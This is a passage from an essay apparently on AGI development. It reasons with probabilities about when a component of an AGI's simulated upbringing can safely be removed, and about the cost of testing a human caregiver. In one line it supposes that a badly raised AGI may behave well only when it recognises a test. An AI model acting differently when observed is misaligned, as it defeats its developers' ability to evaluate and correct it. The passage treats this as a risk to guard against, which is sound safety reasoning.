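
If L is 100 times C, p has to be below 1%. Suppose p starts at 50%, and an equivalence test wrongly passes a component that matters at most 5% of the time and passes a useless one 80% of the time. One passed test then reduces p to about 6%, so even a well-run experiment would not be enough on its own. A second independent pass reduces p to 0.4%.

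The results may not transfer to the AGI, which limits how far p can fall. If there is a 10% chance that the AGI differs from the tested learners in a way that makes the results irrelevant, p can't fall below 5% (10% of 50%), however many seeds the researchers run. Lowering it further would require testing learners that resemble the AGI more closely.

Whoever wants to remove a component should therefore have to prove that removing it is safe, but how much proof they need should depend on the consequences of removing or keeping it. Developers can't count on recognising a badly raised AGI before releasing it, because it may behave well only when it recognises a test. If they could, a mistake would only mean raising another AGI. But delay can also be dangerous if it lets a more careless developer finish first, which raises C. Some components also do harm, so keeping them is not the cautious choice.

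Components that take a lot of resources to provide are worth testing first, while those that take few can stay without any test. A single human caregiver would be among the most resource-intensive. Four hours of care a day for twenty simulated years would take about 29,200 hours at human speed. One person working eight hours every day would need ten years, and a team working in shifts around the clock would need about three years and four months.
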